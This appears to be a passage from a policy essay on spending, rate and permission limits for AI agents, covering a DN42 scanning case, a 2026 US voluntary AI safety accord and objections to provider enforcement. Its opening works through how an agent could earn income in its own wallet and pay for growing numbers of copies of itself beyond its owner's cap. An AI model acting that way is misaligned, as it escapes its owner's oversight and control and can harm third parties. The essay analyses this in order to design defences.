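An owner's spend cap limits only what the agent spends from the owner's accounts. Suppose an owner gives an agent $200 a month, and the agent finds paid work online and receives $60 a day in a wallet it controls. A server that can run a copy of the agent costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day. The agent can pay for one copy from its wallet, outside the $200 cap, and have $12 a day left. If the copy earns as much as the original, the two can soon pay for another, and the number of copies can keep growing as long as each earns more than it costs.

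The owner's best protection is to give the agent no way to open accounts, receive money or copy its own files to another machine. Once an agent has its own income, other companies control the remaining limits. The server company could refuse customers without a verified identity or give new accounts a small quota, and the wallet company could freeze the money. Neither company would be acting for the owner, who may not know that the agent has copied itself.

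### Protecting the customer and protecting the public

Customers should be free to lift a limit that protects them from a bill, as they can with the EU's roaming cut-off. But they must not be able to lift a limit that protects other people from their agent, just as US brokers cannot waive the market access rule.

The spend caps at AWS, Google and OpenAI are meant to protect the customer. The tier caps at the AI companies look more like protection for the public, since a customer can't simply switch them off, but at OpenAI and Google an attacker can get a higher cap by continuing to pay.

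Limits on sending email are the closest existing example of limits that protect the public. They help protect recipients from spam, but Azure's limit also caused trouble for the hacking competition's organisers, who were doing nothing wrong.

A limit that protects the public should be based on something close to the harm. A provider could limit, rather than dollars spent, how many outside systems an account probes in an hour, how many strangers it contacts or how many new accounts it opens.

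The DN42 case needed both kinds of limit. A $50 spending cap would have protected the operator. The scanning limit that the operator promised afterwards would have protected DN42's members, whose small networks absorbed the traffic. So neither the operator nor the agent should have been able to remove the scanning limit. AWS could have enforced it on the servers' network connections and let the operator choose any speed up to the maximum.

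Some lawful customers need to exceed such a limit, such as a security company with permission to scan thousands of its clients' machines. The provider would need to check that permission and grant an exception quickly, and the agent shouldn't be able to approve its own exception.

### The US standards due in January 2027

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms for the companies as "police yourselves", press ahead and project optimism.

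The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

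The published commitments, as Stan lists them and a Reuters report quotes them, mention no limit on spending, rate or permissions. The Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended system access.

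That wording is closest to a limit on permissions, since a narrowly scoped credential is one way to keep a model out of other systems. But the White House describes controls that "monitor" models, and a company could satisfy that with an alert. A stronger standard would require the company to block any connection not approved in advance.

The companies haven't yet had to implement their standards, which could still include hard limits. Even then, the commitments concern the companies' own controls and don't promise customers a spend cap. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them, so the accord includes only one of the three big cloud providers whose caps an agent's owner is most likely to depend on.

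### Objections to making providers enforce limits

#### Power in a few companies

If cloud and AI companies had to decide which agents may operate, they would gain power over their customers and competitors. Google, for example, sells its own models and agents and rents computing to other AI companies. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could promote its own agents by making its ID or reputation system incompatible with others. Heim and colleagues write that small providers may struggle to afford the checks, which would leave the largest providers with even more of the market.

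A bad system could also be hard to replace once everyone depended on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet providers use to tell one another where to send traffic. The protocol doesn't verify these announcements, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took the site offline worldwide. Even so, providers have been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

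Governments could reduce these risks by writing the rules themselves, requiring open standards and giving customers a right of appeal. Providers would still carry out the refusals, so somebody would have to audit them.

#### Surveillance

A provider that has to judge what an agent is doing will want to see more of its customers' activity, and governments may want to see it too. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Chan and colleagues worry that linking agents to people could expose the agents' users to harassment and deter whistleblowers.

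Heim and colleagues respond to privacy concerns mainly by arguing that their scheme would cover only a few large companies, whose computing records reveal little about private individuals. This argument is reasonable for training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, but it doesn't apply to agents, because a rule that covered every agent would affect millions of people, including those who use one to arrange medical appointments.

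Limits on amounts are easier to justify on privacy grounds than limits on an agent's purpose, because providers need much less information to enforce them. A token bucket requires only two numbers for each customer, and a provider can count how many addresses a server contacts without reading what the server sends. Enforcing a limit on purpose may require the provider to read the agent's instructions.

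#### Harm to lawful users

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate detection system will mostly flag lawful customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers who run agents, and 100 of them are attackers. If its system catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 lawful customers. Shutting down every flagged account would cut off about 100 lawful customers for each attacker, including some who run shops or clinics.

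The provider could do less damage by blocking only the suspicious action, such as mass scanning, until a person had reviewed it. If each review took 15 minutes, the roughly 10,000 cases would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year for one employee. A provider could afford that, but customers would have to wait unless the provider hired enough reviewers to handle cases as they arrived.
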